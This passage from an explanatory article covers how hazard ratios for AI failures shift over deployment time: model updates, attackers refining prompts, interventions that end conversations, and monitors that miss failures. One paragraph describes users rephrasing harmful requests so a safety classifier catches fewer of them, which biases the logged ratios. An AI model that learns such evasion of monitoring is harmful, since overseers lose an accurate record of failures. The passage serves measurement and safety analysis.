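### What changes over calendar time

An analyst may also want to know whether a factor's effect changes over months of deployment. A model's predictions can get worse as the world moves away from its training data, even if its weights stay fixed. Engineers call this *model ageing*, although the inputs, or their relation to the right answers, have changed rather than the model.

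Ageing by itself changes a model's baseline error rate, but not the relative effect of a risk factor. Suppose a hospital's prediction model is wrong for 4% of patients scanned on one machine and 8% of those scanned on another. A year later, the error rates are 6% and 12%, so the ratio between the machines is still 2. If the second rate had risen to 18%, the ratio would have grown to 3. Overall accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so a study would have to report the error rate for each machine by time since deployment.

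With chatbots and agents, the developer usually changes the system too. Suppose failures are three times as common in sensitive conversations as in others, and an update cuts them by 70% in sensitive conversations only. The ratio then drops from 3 to 0.9. An analyst who counted time from the product's launch would see the effect fade and reverse, even if it was constant under each model. OpenAI also added hotlines, routing and reminders to take breaks around the time of its update, so conversations before and after differ in more than the model.

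The same problem affected Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that the project's second phase introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once. Business improved, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

Users also change. Early adopters may give easier or harder tasks than later customers. Attackers drop prompts that fail and share those that work, so the average attack gets stronger over the months. This is a change in the factor's level, but if an analyst records only whether a conversation contained an attack, the model will seem to have become more vulnerable to the same attack.

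Interventions affect which conversations continue. ChatGPT suggests breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI's reviewers can ban users who plan to harm others. If the company stops the most dangerous conversations, the remaining ones will look safer (see the section on selection). A user in crisis may also start a new chat while the crisis continues, so the result depends on whether the analyst tracks conversations or people.

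Finally, logs contain only the failures that someone or something detected. OpenAI acknowledges that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how severe a message is and fail to block it. The ratio in the logs is

recorded ratio = true ratio × (share of exposed failures detected / share of unexposed failures detected).

If the true ratio is 3 and a monitor catches 80% of failures in both groups, the recorded ratio is also 3. If users then learn to phrase harmful requests so that the monitor catches only 40% of failures in the exposed group, the recorded ratio falls to 1.5, even though the true ratio is still 3. To correct for this, the developer needs people to review a random sample of conversations, including those the monitor passed as safe.

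Neither OpenAI's published figures nor the account of Project Vend is detailed enough to test for proportional hazards. For every conversation, an analyst would need to know which version of the system was running, what the level of the risk factor was at each reply, when the first failure occurred, and why the conversation ended. Bouke's audit found that published test data are rarely that complete either.

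A developer with access to such records could also keep an old version running in a random share of conversations, so that on any given date both versions would face the same kinds of users and attacks. A change in the old version's hazard ratio would come from changes in the world or its users, while a difference between the versions would come from the update. If the old version is known to endanger users, the developer can't responsibly keep it running. It could still replay recorded conversations through the old model and compare its next reply with the recorded one, although this wouldn't show how users would have responded.
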